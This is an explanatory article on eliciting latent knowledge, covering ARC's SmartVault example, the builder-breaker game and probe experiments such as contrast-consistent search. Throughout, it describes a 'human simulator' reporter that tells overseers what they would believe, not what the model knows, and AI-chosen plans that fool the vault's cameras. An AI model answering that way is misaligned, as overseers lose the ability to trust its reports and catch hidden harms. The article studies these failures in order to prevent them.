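# Why experiments can show that a method for eliciting latent knowledge fails, but not that it always works

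## Getting a model to report what it knows in every possible case

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but need not state in its output. For instance, a model may have to work out that a burglar will tamper with a camera to forecast the camera's footage correctly, but it outputs only the footage. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a way to train such a model to answer questions honestly about events off screen that would work however the model came to reason internally. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence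 Research Institute had earlier studied a closely related problem called ontology identification, which is matching the concepts in a machine's model of the world to a person's concepts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the specific proposals in that report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The problem is still current. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to generalise to stronger oversight, states it in the terms used in 2021. Anthropic lists it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, as opposed to those with a public benchmark.

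### The SmartVault

The report's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate them all and leaves the job to an AI system. The system's central component is a predictor, the model whose knowledge is at issue. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch some of these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast footage gets the best predicted judgement.

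People can follow a few simple actions, but not most of the sequences that the search considers. One of these may end with a thief leaving a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that still shows the diamond after it is gone. The search compares only the footage, which looks excellent in either case.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more cameras, perhaps including some that watch one another, but they would rather get the predictor to report what it knows than rely on extra sensors. Those sensors may not be enough against a system that executes very sophisticated plans, and the owner would have to find out by experience. The researchers also dislike an arrangement in which the owner keeps adding sensors while a powerful search keeps looking for plans that get around them.

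That idea rests on inferring what the predictor contains from what it forecasts correctly. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond. If the predictor forecasts that video correctly, its computation must have taken the tampering into account, or the forecast would have been wrong. To get at this information, researchers use a reporter, which is anything that answers questions about what the predictor knows. In the SmartVault, the reporter is a second output head, an extra part of the network that shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but answers questions instead of producing video. A reporter can also be a separate small classifier or the model itself answering in words.

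The owner asks the reporter whether the diamond is still in the room. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, Ajeya Cotra explained that a thief may use technology that no human could understand, but a human would still understand that the diamond is gone. If the reporter says no, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft works.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

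To work out what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. This is a graph of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. An observation of some variables can be used to infer how likely the values of the others are. The human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such node, and may instead have one for every point in space, whose value is what is at that point.

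A direct translator is a reporter that answers from what the predictor itself represents as true. Here it would go through the points, find the one where the diamond is, and look up which of the human's categories that point falls under. A human simulator is a reporter that answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same observations. It takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and reports the conclusion. Asking a human simulator whether it is honest does not help. In an imagined exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the model calculates what the questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes.

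The table compares the two on whether the diamond is still in the room. An event is visible if a person can tell what happened from the footage and the actions, and hidden if the footage looks normal and a person cannot tell.

| Event | Can a person label it reliably? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, visible: the vault shuts a door and the diamond stays put | Yes | Still there | Still there |
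| Theft, visible: the camera shows a thief taking the diamond | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| No theft, hidden: the vault runs a plan nobody can follow and the diamond stays put | No | Still there | Still there |
| Theft, hidden: a thief takes the diamond and the camera goes on showing it | No | Gone | Still there |

The answers differ only for the hidden theft, which is the event the owner wanted a reporter for and which no person can label.

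### Why training on easy questions does not choose between them

A method here is a training or search procedure that produces a reporter. The baseline method is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer and hope that it also answers the others honestly. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens. Sometimes it tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. People label these scenes, and the reporter learns to reproduce the labels. Christiano and colleagues find it initially plausible that this would work, since the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and translating it may be the most natural way to answer.

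Labels alone cannot bring this about. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The label for scene *x* is *h(x)*, the answer a person would give about it, and *t(x)* is what the predictor represents as true. The human simulator outputs *h(x)*, so its loss is zero on any set of labelled scenes. The direct translator outputs *t(x)*, so its loss is zero if *t(x)* = *h(x)* on every scene in the set. Both losses are therefore zero when all the scenes come from the first two rows of the table and the labellers make no mistakes. Which of the two training produces then depends on the procedure's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it settle on one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues had no argument that it would settle on the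 direct translator.

They set aside reporters that behave arbitrarily on new inputs, such as one that answers correctly until the year 2022 and then says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularisation (techniques, like stopping training early, that discourage contrived solutions) to deal with those. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows one coherent rule on every scene.

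Labelling errors break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose a thief fooled the labeller in three of 10,000 labelled scenes. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator gives the true answer in those three scenes, and the loss penalizes it for each one. Such errors are hard to avoid in large datasets, since collecting a billion labels without a single mistake requires an error rate below about one in a billion.

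Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat labelling errors as the lesser difficulty. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgement on doubtful scenes, and researchers could find the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and relabel them more carefully. They also think that a method that reliably produced the direct translator from perfect labels would tolerate a few bad ones. They focus instead on the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, which remains even when the labels are perfect.

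### The builder and the breaker

ARC did this research through a game in which a builder proposes methods and a breaker looks for a case where the method fails. The baseline and its failure make up one round. A case is a possible situation, consisting of a predictor that reasons in a particular way, its overseers, and its inputs. A round runs as follows.

1. The builder proposes a method, for instance training on questions that people can answer with confidence.
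2. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail, for instance a predictor and a human who reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method ought to produce in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the case is implausible. He can ask for more detail, and try to show that the details contradict one another or that the method would yield the good reporter after all.

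If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. The case is a counterexample if the argument fails, the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor knows the right answer. The builder then has to find another method.

The fifth step sometimes rules out a bad case. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a case he built against one of his own proposals. He imagined a model that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms. This was inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then imagined a model that treats some of the world in a rough, high-level way but still uses concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or simply alien to them, and this raised the same difficulty for his proposal.

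In the next round in the ARC report, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator supplies the labels. Suppose the operator thinks of software vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 in the camera and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets some labels wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a person who checks every vulnerability a human could think of. This reporter matches the labels as well as the direct translator does, but it still misses an attack that exploits a physical effect in transistors that no human understands.

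The builder then gives people AI assistants that do science for them, so that the operator can understand and label more. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than any process that people can follow. A future system that predicts how proteins fold might need far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If resources are limited, the predictor may therefore know things that neither the people nor their assistants have learned. Christiano and colleagues then consider methods that penalise features of the bad reporter itself, such as its complexity or computing time. They describe counterexamples to these methods too, but consider some of the counterexamples far from conclusive.

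In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and offered money for any strategy that handled the counterexamples already published, even if a new counterexample would defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

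### The worst-case standard and the limit on cost

The game sets a worst-case standard, under which a method must work in every plausible case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues apply this standard even to a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net. They expect any real model to reason in a messier way, with heuristics, special-purpose shortcuts and algorithms nobody has thought of. But a Bayes net predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a method must work on it too. They also doubt that messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train, since a messy model probably still does something like this inference among other things.

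Their main reason for such a strict standard is timing. A method that suits AI of roughly human ability may depend on people understanding what a model does, and it may stop working soon after models overtake people in the fields that matter. Clear warnings may be hard to get before the danger is close, and rapid progress would leave little time to develop a replacement. A method that meets the worst-case standard would keep working however far developers scale up their models. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that it is often easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also work through simple or extreme toy cases on paper, so they can test many ideas in the time it takes to implement one.

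The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit some important structure in realistic models. Such a strategy could work well on every network anyone ever trains. Many people have also told Christiano that the task is impossible because any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions. He is not confident that they are mistaken, and in 2021 he put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. He also does not expect a proof of safety for alignment methods in general. The best outcome he foresees is convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure. Even then, experiments might turn up one nobody had anticipated.

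Christiano and colleagues also require a method to compare well with an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train if they did not care about honest answers. The modified model must take a similar amount of computation to train and a similar time to run, and it must do its original task with a similar loss when nobody asks it a question. When somebody does ask, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

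The reason for this requirement is largely economic. If systems that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them despite the risk, and a safe version at many times the price would do little to reduce that incentive. The requirement also explains why the breaker's point about proteins counts as a reply. AI assistants might well teach people everything the predictor knows, given enough time and computation, but a method that depends on this would be too expensive.

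### What an experiment can add

The game takes place on paper, whereas much of the experimental work uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. Given the activations for a statement, a probe might output "true" or "false", which makes it a reporter in the sense used here. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work on probes, along with findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, as a sign that a model often has the relevant knowledge before its outputs reliably express it.

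An experimenter can test a probe, or any other reporter, on questions whose true answers he can establish for himself. If the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer although the predictor knows the right one, the method that produced the reporter has a counterexample and fails the worst-case standard, however it performs elsewhere. If every answer is right, the experiment shows only that the method worked in the cases he tried, while the standard also covers the cases he did not. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent work from the Alignment Research Center, applies a similar caution in its rule that one should never assume that behaviour one has not seen resembles behaviour one has. An experiment can thus show that a method fails, but no number of successful experiments can justify the claim that it has no counterexample.

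## What counts as a reporter failing

To show that a reporter has failed, an experimenter has to establish both that its answer is plainly wrong and that the predictor knows the right one. The first can be done with a checkable question, one whose true answer the experimenter can find without relying on the reporter. The second is harder because it requires some way to tell what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues give three conditions for a failure and a longer list of signs of knowledge, but do not claim to have a formal definition.

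### The three conditions

To win a round of the game, the breaker has to argue three things about the reporter's answer.

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete that a person can easily understand, and that the situation is a central example of it, not a borderline one.
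3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while the answer denies that the event happened.

Suppose the SmartVault is about to swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predictor correctly forecasts footage that still appears to show the diamond. The predictor can also predict what people write about diamonds and about things being "still in the room". If the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room, all three conditions hold.

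The conditions would not all hold if somebody replaced the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an atypical example of robbery, so the second condition is in doubt whatever the reporter answers.

### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues call their version of the problem "narrow" because it leaves out such borderline cases. It covers only questions that the person asking already understands, and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. The reporter does not have to explain new concepts.

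The reporter must distinguish the ordinary causal history of an observation from abnormal ones that would look the same. If a camera shows healthy people, the ordinary history is that the people are healthy and a working camera recorded them. The camera might instead be pointing at a moving picture, or at automata built to look human. In such cases the reporter must not give the ordinary history. It doesn't have to describe what happened, and may even attribute the observation to chance.

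This helps with puzzles about identity such as the ship of Theseus, in which people replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals is left. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields. A person asks it whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though its model may contain no lasting object for the chair. If somebody has replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people could argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would be unambiguously wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. A method can therefore fail on the question of why the chair looks the same, even if nobody can settle whether it is the same chair.

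Christiano and colleagues' miasma example is less clear-cut. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it attribute flu to miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation these people have for such a pattern. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a bioterrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, they would like the AI to say that there was no miasma. But they would not accept a different answer in either case as a compelling counterexample, because the theory of miasma is too poor to give the question a definite meaning.

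Whether a reporter has failed also depends on what people expect an explanation to cover. Suppose a tiny machine in Bob's brain influences his neurons. If someone asks him for a random number and the machine makes him say 7, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no better one for such a choice. But if someone asks him for the capital of France and the machine computes "Paris" and makes him say it, a reporter that says he learned this in school is plainly wrong.

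Christiano and colleagues would start with narrow elicitation even if they eventually needed more, and they think there is a good chance it is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. A method that made only debatable mistakes would also be a large advance on existing methods.

### Signs that a model knows

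An appendix to the ARC report describes in more detail what counts as evidence that a model knows something. It considers a model that receives an input *x* and a question about some fact *Z*, and gives the answer *A* instead of a better answer *A′*. The following features together strongly suggest that the model knew *A′* was better.

- The question is unambiguously about *Z*, which is something in the real world, both for this input and in the relevant training examples.
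- *A* and *A′* are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the difference is large compared with the uncertainty about it.
- *Z* has observable effects that people approximately understand.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words. It would answer correctly in cases where people could work out *Z* themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
- *Z* matters for the model's original task, so that the best output would have been different if *Z* had been different.
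- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with *Z*, and this correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss.
- On the input *x* in particular, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would in a counterfactual world where *A* was the better answer, and this is due to the same feature.

The sixth item excludes features that only correlate with the fact. Suppose thieves usually tamper with the camera at night, and the predictor tracks the time of day to forecast the lighting. A probe could then predict tampering fairly well from the time-of-day feature. But that feature lowers the predictor's loss only by helping it forecast the lighting, so it doesn't show that the predictor knows about tampering. A better candidate would be a feature that rises when someone tampers with the camera and whose removal makes the predictor worse at forecasting what a tampered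 camera will show.

The last item is about the particular occasion, because a predictor might recognise most tampering and still miss one clever attack. Suppose a thief takes the diamond while the camera goes on showing it, and the predictor forecasts exactly this footage. The forecast has a low loss only because the thief tampered with the camera, which would otherwise have shown an empty pedestal. If the predictor's feature for tampering produced the forecast, the predictor knew about the tampering in this case too.

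Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these features are necessary, and they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation. They also allow that a breaker might produce a case that has all seven features even though the model did not really know the answer. They leave the final decision to human judgement, which they find unsatisfying but workable because the methods proposed so far fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew.

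A purely behavioural definition of belief does not work for eliciting latent knowledge, although it would be easier to apply. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses one from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs that claim or something consistent with it. A model that always tells its owner that the diamond is safe would then count as believing it, and no consistent answer could conflict with the model's beliefs.

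In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look inside the model instead. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and they warn against relying on any one of these alone. The use standard, which requires roughly that the representation guide what the model does, is the closest to the causal item on ARC's list.

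### Wrong answers with other causes

A reporter can give a wrong answer because the predictor lacks the relevant information, which no method could elicit. For example, a person who operates the vault to fool observers may think of a trick that also fools the predictor, and then even a direct translator gives the wrong answer. Comparing the predictor's forecast with the actual footage is a partial check for this, since a predictor that misses the trick will probably also predict the footage incorrectly.

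The question may also be ambiguous. "B58" is the name of both a Volvo bus and a BMW engine, so a model that answers "BMW" when asked who makes the B58 is clearly wrong only if the question is about the Volvo bus.

When the reporter is a probe, it may have learned to read an unrelated feature, like the probe that followed a character's opinion. If the predictor knows the right answer, then the method that trained the probe has failed. But the probe's wrong answer does not show that the predictor believes that answer, or that it lacks the information a better probe would find.

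Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but the probes did badly on negated versions of the same statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe of the same kind on the negated statements, and it separated true from false about as well as the earlier probes had on the original statements. They concluded that the poor results came from the earlier probes, not from the model's representations.

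### Counterexamples on paper and in trained networks

A counterexample on paper only needs to be a coherent hypothetical case. The breaker fills in the details that affect whether the method works, such as how the predictor reasons, and leaves out the rest. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because he expects he could formalise it. If a vague case turns out to be hard to make precise, they take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far.

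*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay on this way of working, contains a case small enough to check by hand. Two cameras, *x* and *y*, watch a diamond. The variable *d* is true if the diamond is there, and *hx* and *hy* are true if someone has hacked the camera in question. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera:

*x* = *d* OR *hx*

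*y* = *d* OR *hy*

A reporter that outputs *d* is a good direct translator. One that outputs *x* AND *y* is a bad reporter, because it reports the diamond as present whenever both cameras show it. The two disagree in only one of the three variables' eight possible combinations, where the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras, so training data that lacks this combination can't distinguish them.

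The essay also describes a version that is too simple to be useful. If a single hack *h* affects both cameras, then *x* and *y* both equal *d* OR *h*. Swapping *d* and *h* leaves the formulas unchanged, so they don't show which variable is the diamond and which is the hack. The essay treats this as a reason to ask what structure the toy model is missing. A wrong answer here would be weak evidence against a method, since this predictor contains nothing a reporter could use to get the answer right.

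Working on paper lets researchers test many strategies in the time it takes to implement one, and it can cover problems that today's models are too weak to exhibit. But a counterexample on paper only shows that a failure is possible. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he does not know whether or when one of his failure stories, about a system that hacks its cameras, would come true. It is also hard to tell on paper what a method will produce in realistic models. The essay on theoretical research gives the example of training a model to imitate human answers and hoping that it generalises well.

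Finding the failure in a trained network shows that real training can produce such a reporter. Experimenters can also measure how often the failure occurs by repeating the training or trying other models and questions. Anyone deciding whether to use a method needs to know this frequency, and a hypothetical case doesn't provide it. The frequency doesn't matter under the worst-case standard, because one plausible case is enough to rule out a method.

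The experiment takes more time and computation than an argument on paper, and it can only test models that exist, on questions whose answers can be checked. Its result is also less certain, because the experimenter has to find evidence that the network represents the theft, while the breaker working on paper can stipulate that the predictor does.

### Showing that a present-day model knew the answer

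Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that language models encode but do not express. They count a model as knowing the answer to a question to the extent that it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For a given way of scoring the answers,

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

They calculated *K* separately for scores based on the model's output probabilities and for the scores of a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every output score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

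One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The third column is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the fourth is the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Generates it | Judges it "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
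| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

If we treat the model's own output as the reporter, its most likely answer is "BMW", which is wrong. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. This looks like a failure in ARC's sense, but it isn't clear that the third condition is met. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" slightly under a 50% chance of being correct, and a probe that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would also have ranked the two Volvo answers highest.

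The pattern across the whole study is harder to explain away. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every model and every type of question, the probe had a higher average *K* than any output score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Grading all these attempts with another model took a lot of computation, so Gekhman and colleagues only tested models with seven to nine billion parameters.

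They point out that a probe can do well on single statements by detecting the model's uncertainty, since a model may represent an answer as doubtful without representing the right one. Ranking many answers to the same question makes this explanation less likely. But they did not test whether the model uses the information that the probe reads, so the causal item on ARC's list remains unresolved. Their definition also averages over every phrasing of a question, but they had the resources to test only one phrasing of each.

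In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with seven billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on school science questions after the questions were paraphrased. Most of the answers that changed went from right to wrong, but a fair number went from wrong to right. The changes from wrong to right could mean that the model knew the answer all along and failed to give it, but some could be lucky guesses, and the new wording may have helped the model work out the answer for the first time.

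Haller and colleagues tested whether rewording disturbs the model's knowledge or only its answers. They altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions, so that a probe couldn't fail merely because it had learned from ordinary text. On one set of simple statements, the probes initially separated true from false almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell as the text became less like ordinary text, and it fell about as steeply for questions the model answers correctly in their usual form.

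So a wrong answer to a reworded question may reflect ignorance, even if the model answers the original correctly. The probe results do not prove this, because the probes read the activations only at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each statement, and the information could be elsewhere in the network. Some of the alterations, such as random punctuation, are also unlike anything a user would normally write.

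Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far a model's internal representations of facts and mathematics problems it already got right moved when they changed the wording, format, context or language. They also tested accuracy on kinds of rewording that they had left out of this measurement. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 83.8% on items with stable representations and 66.3% on items with unstable ones. Larger models were not reliably more stable. From the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 32-billion-parameter version, average accuracy rose while stability fell.

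They also intervened in the computation, which is closer to ARC's causal criterion. While a model processed a reworded question, they replaced its internal state at the last token with its state from the original wording. In the last quarter of the network's layers, this restored the right answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when the state came from a different question of the same type. Around the middle of the network, the two rates were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.36.

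The late internal state carries information about the particular answer, and the model's output depends on it. But the state that restored the answer came from the original question, so the experiment does not show that the information was present while the model was getting the reworded question wrong. The last item on ARC's list requires the model to have the knowledge on that same input. A state from that late in the network may also encode little more than the word the model is about to output.

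In the SmartVault, the predictor has a second output, the footage, and a correct forecast is evidence of what it knew on that occasion. A model that answers trivia questions has no second output unless the experimenter adds one, for example by setting another task that requires knowing who made the Volvo B58. Suppose the model succeeds at that task but still names BMW as the maker in the same run, and disabling the feature that represents the maker makes it fail the task. The experimenter then has much better evidence that the model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

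## Experiments in which a probe tracked something other than the truth

Human labels cover only what people can check, so a probe trained on them may learn to answer as a person would. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give logically consistent answers to yes-no questions, in the hope that only the truth is consistent enough. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can be equally consistent. They also trained CCS probes that tracked a random word or a character's opinion rather than the truth.

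### How contrast-consistent search works

The input is a list of yes-no questions without answers. For each question *q*, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, which consists of the question followed by each of the two answers:

*x*⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes"

*x*⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No"

Burns and colleagues run the language model on two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the activations, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻). One text is true and the other is false. The probe is supposed to find the difference in truth, but the difference in the last word is much easier to find. To remove the difference in the last word, they normalise the activations by subtracting the mean activation of all texts with the same last word. If μ⁺ is the mean for "Yes" and μ⁻ the mean for "No", the probe receives φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺ and φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻.

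The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a value *p* between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also meets this condition, so the confidence loss penalises probes when both probabilities are well above zero. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a total loss of 0.25.

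To answer a question, the experimenter averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which gives 0.85 in this example, and treats an average above 0.5 as a yes. But a perfect probe and one that reverses every answer have the same loss, so the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, though they also described a way to choose between the readings without labels.

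Burns et al. justified the method by claiming that truth has a consistent structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share. They tested it on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as classifying film reviews, answering questions about a passage and choosing the right ending for a story. They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

The averages exclude one model because it had seen most of the datasets in training. Across the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 3.2 percentage points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

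Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was right on some questions that the model now got wrong. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Collin Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge.

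### Any yes-no feature can have a loss of zero

The first theorem by Farquhar and colleagues has a two-line proof. Let *h* be any yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters, with *h*(*q*) = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take a probe that outputs *h*(*q*) for *x*⁺ and 1 − *h*(*q*) for *x*⁻, and substitute these values into the losses:

consistency loss = [*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² = [*h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*)]² = 0

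confidence loss = min{*h*(*q*), 1 − *h*(*q*)}² = 0, because *h*(*q*) is either 0 or 1

Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal, and it answers every question *q* with *h*(*q*). "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe that tracks whether the number of letters is odd answers no, with zero loss. The direct translator and the human simulator also had equal losses when people labelled every training scene correctly.

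Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for real probes, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. For any probe and any set of answers, a second probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss, provided the confidence loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. Wherever the first probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the second probe replaces both outputs *p* with 1 − *p*. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which turns a yes into a no. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it depends on how close the smaller output is to 0 but not on how close the larger one is to 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias, so they used the square of the smallest of *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is 0.01 for both probes.

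The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can track the number of letters only if the model's activations represent it in a suitable form. Which optimal probe training finds depends on inductive bias, and Farquhar and colleagues knew of no argument that this bias would favour truth. It still might in practice, so they tested whether it did.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

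They used three models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained every kind of probe with 50 random seeds, once on ordinary prompts and once on altered ones. Besides CCS, they tried two standard unsupervised methods that use the same contrast pairs but not the consistency loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

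In the simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text about a film review. With ordinary prompts, all three methods separated Chinchilla's activations for positive and negative reviews with high accuracy. With the extra word, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as chance. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

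A probe that only detected the word "Banana" would have a high loss. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so the probe would output 1 for both or 0 for both, and the consistency loss would be 1 either way. A low-loss probe that separates the two words has to output 1 for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. A linear probe cannot compute this from one feature for the label and another for the word, so Chinchilla's activations must already have contained something that combined them.

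The next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert at classifying film reviews, whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the prompt gave Alice's opinion of it, chosen at random as positive or negative, then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". All three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the review itself. The CCS probes showed this pattern more uniformly than in the experiment with random words.

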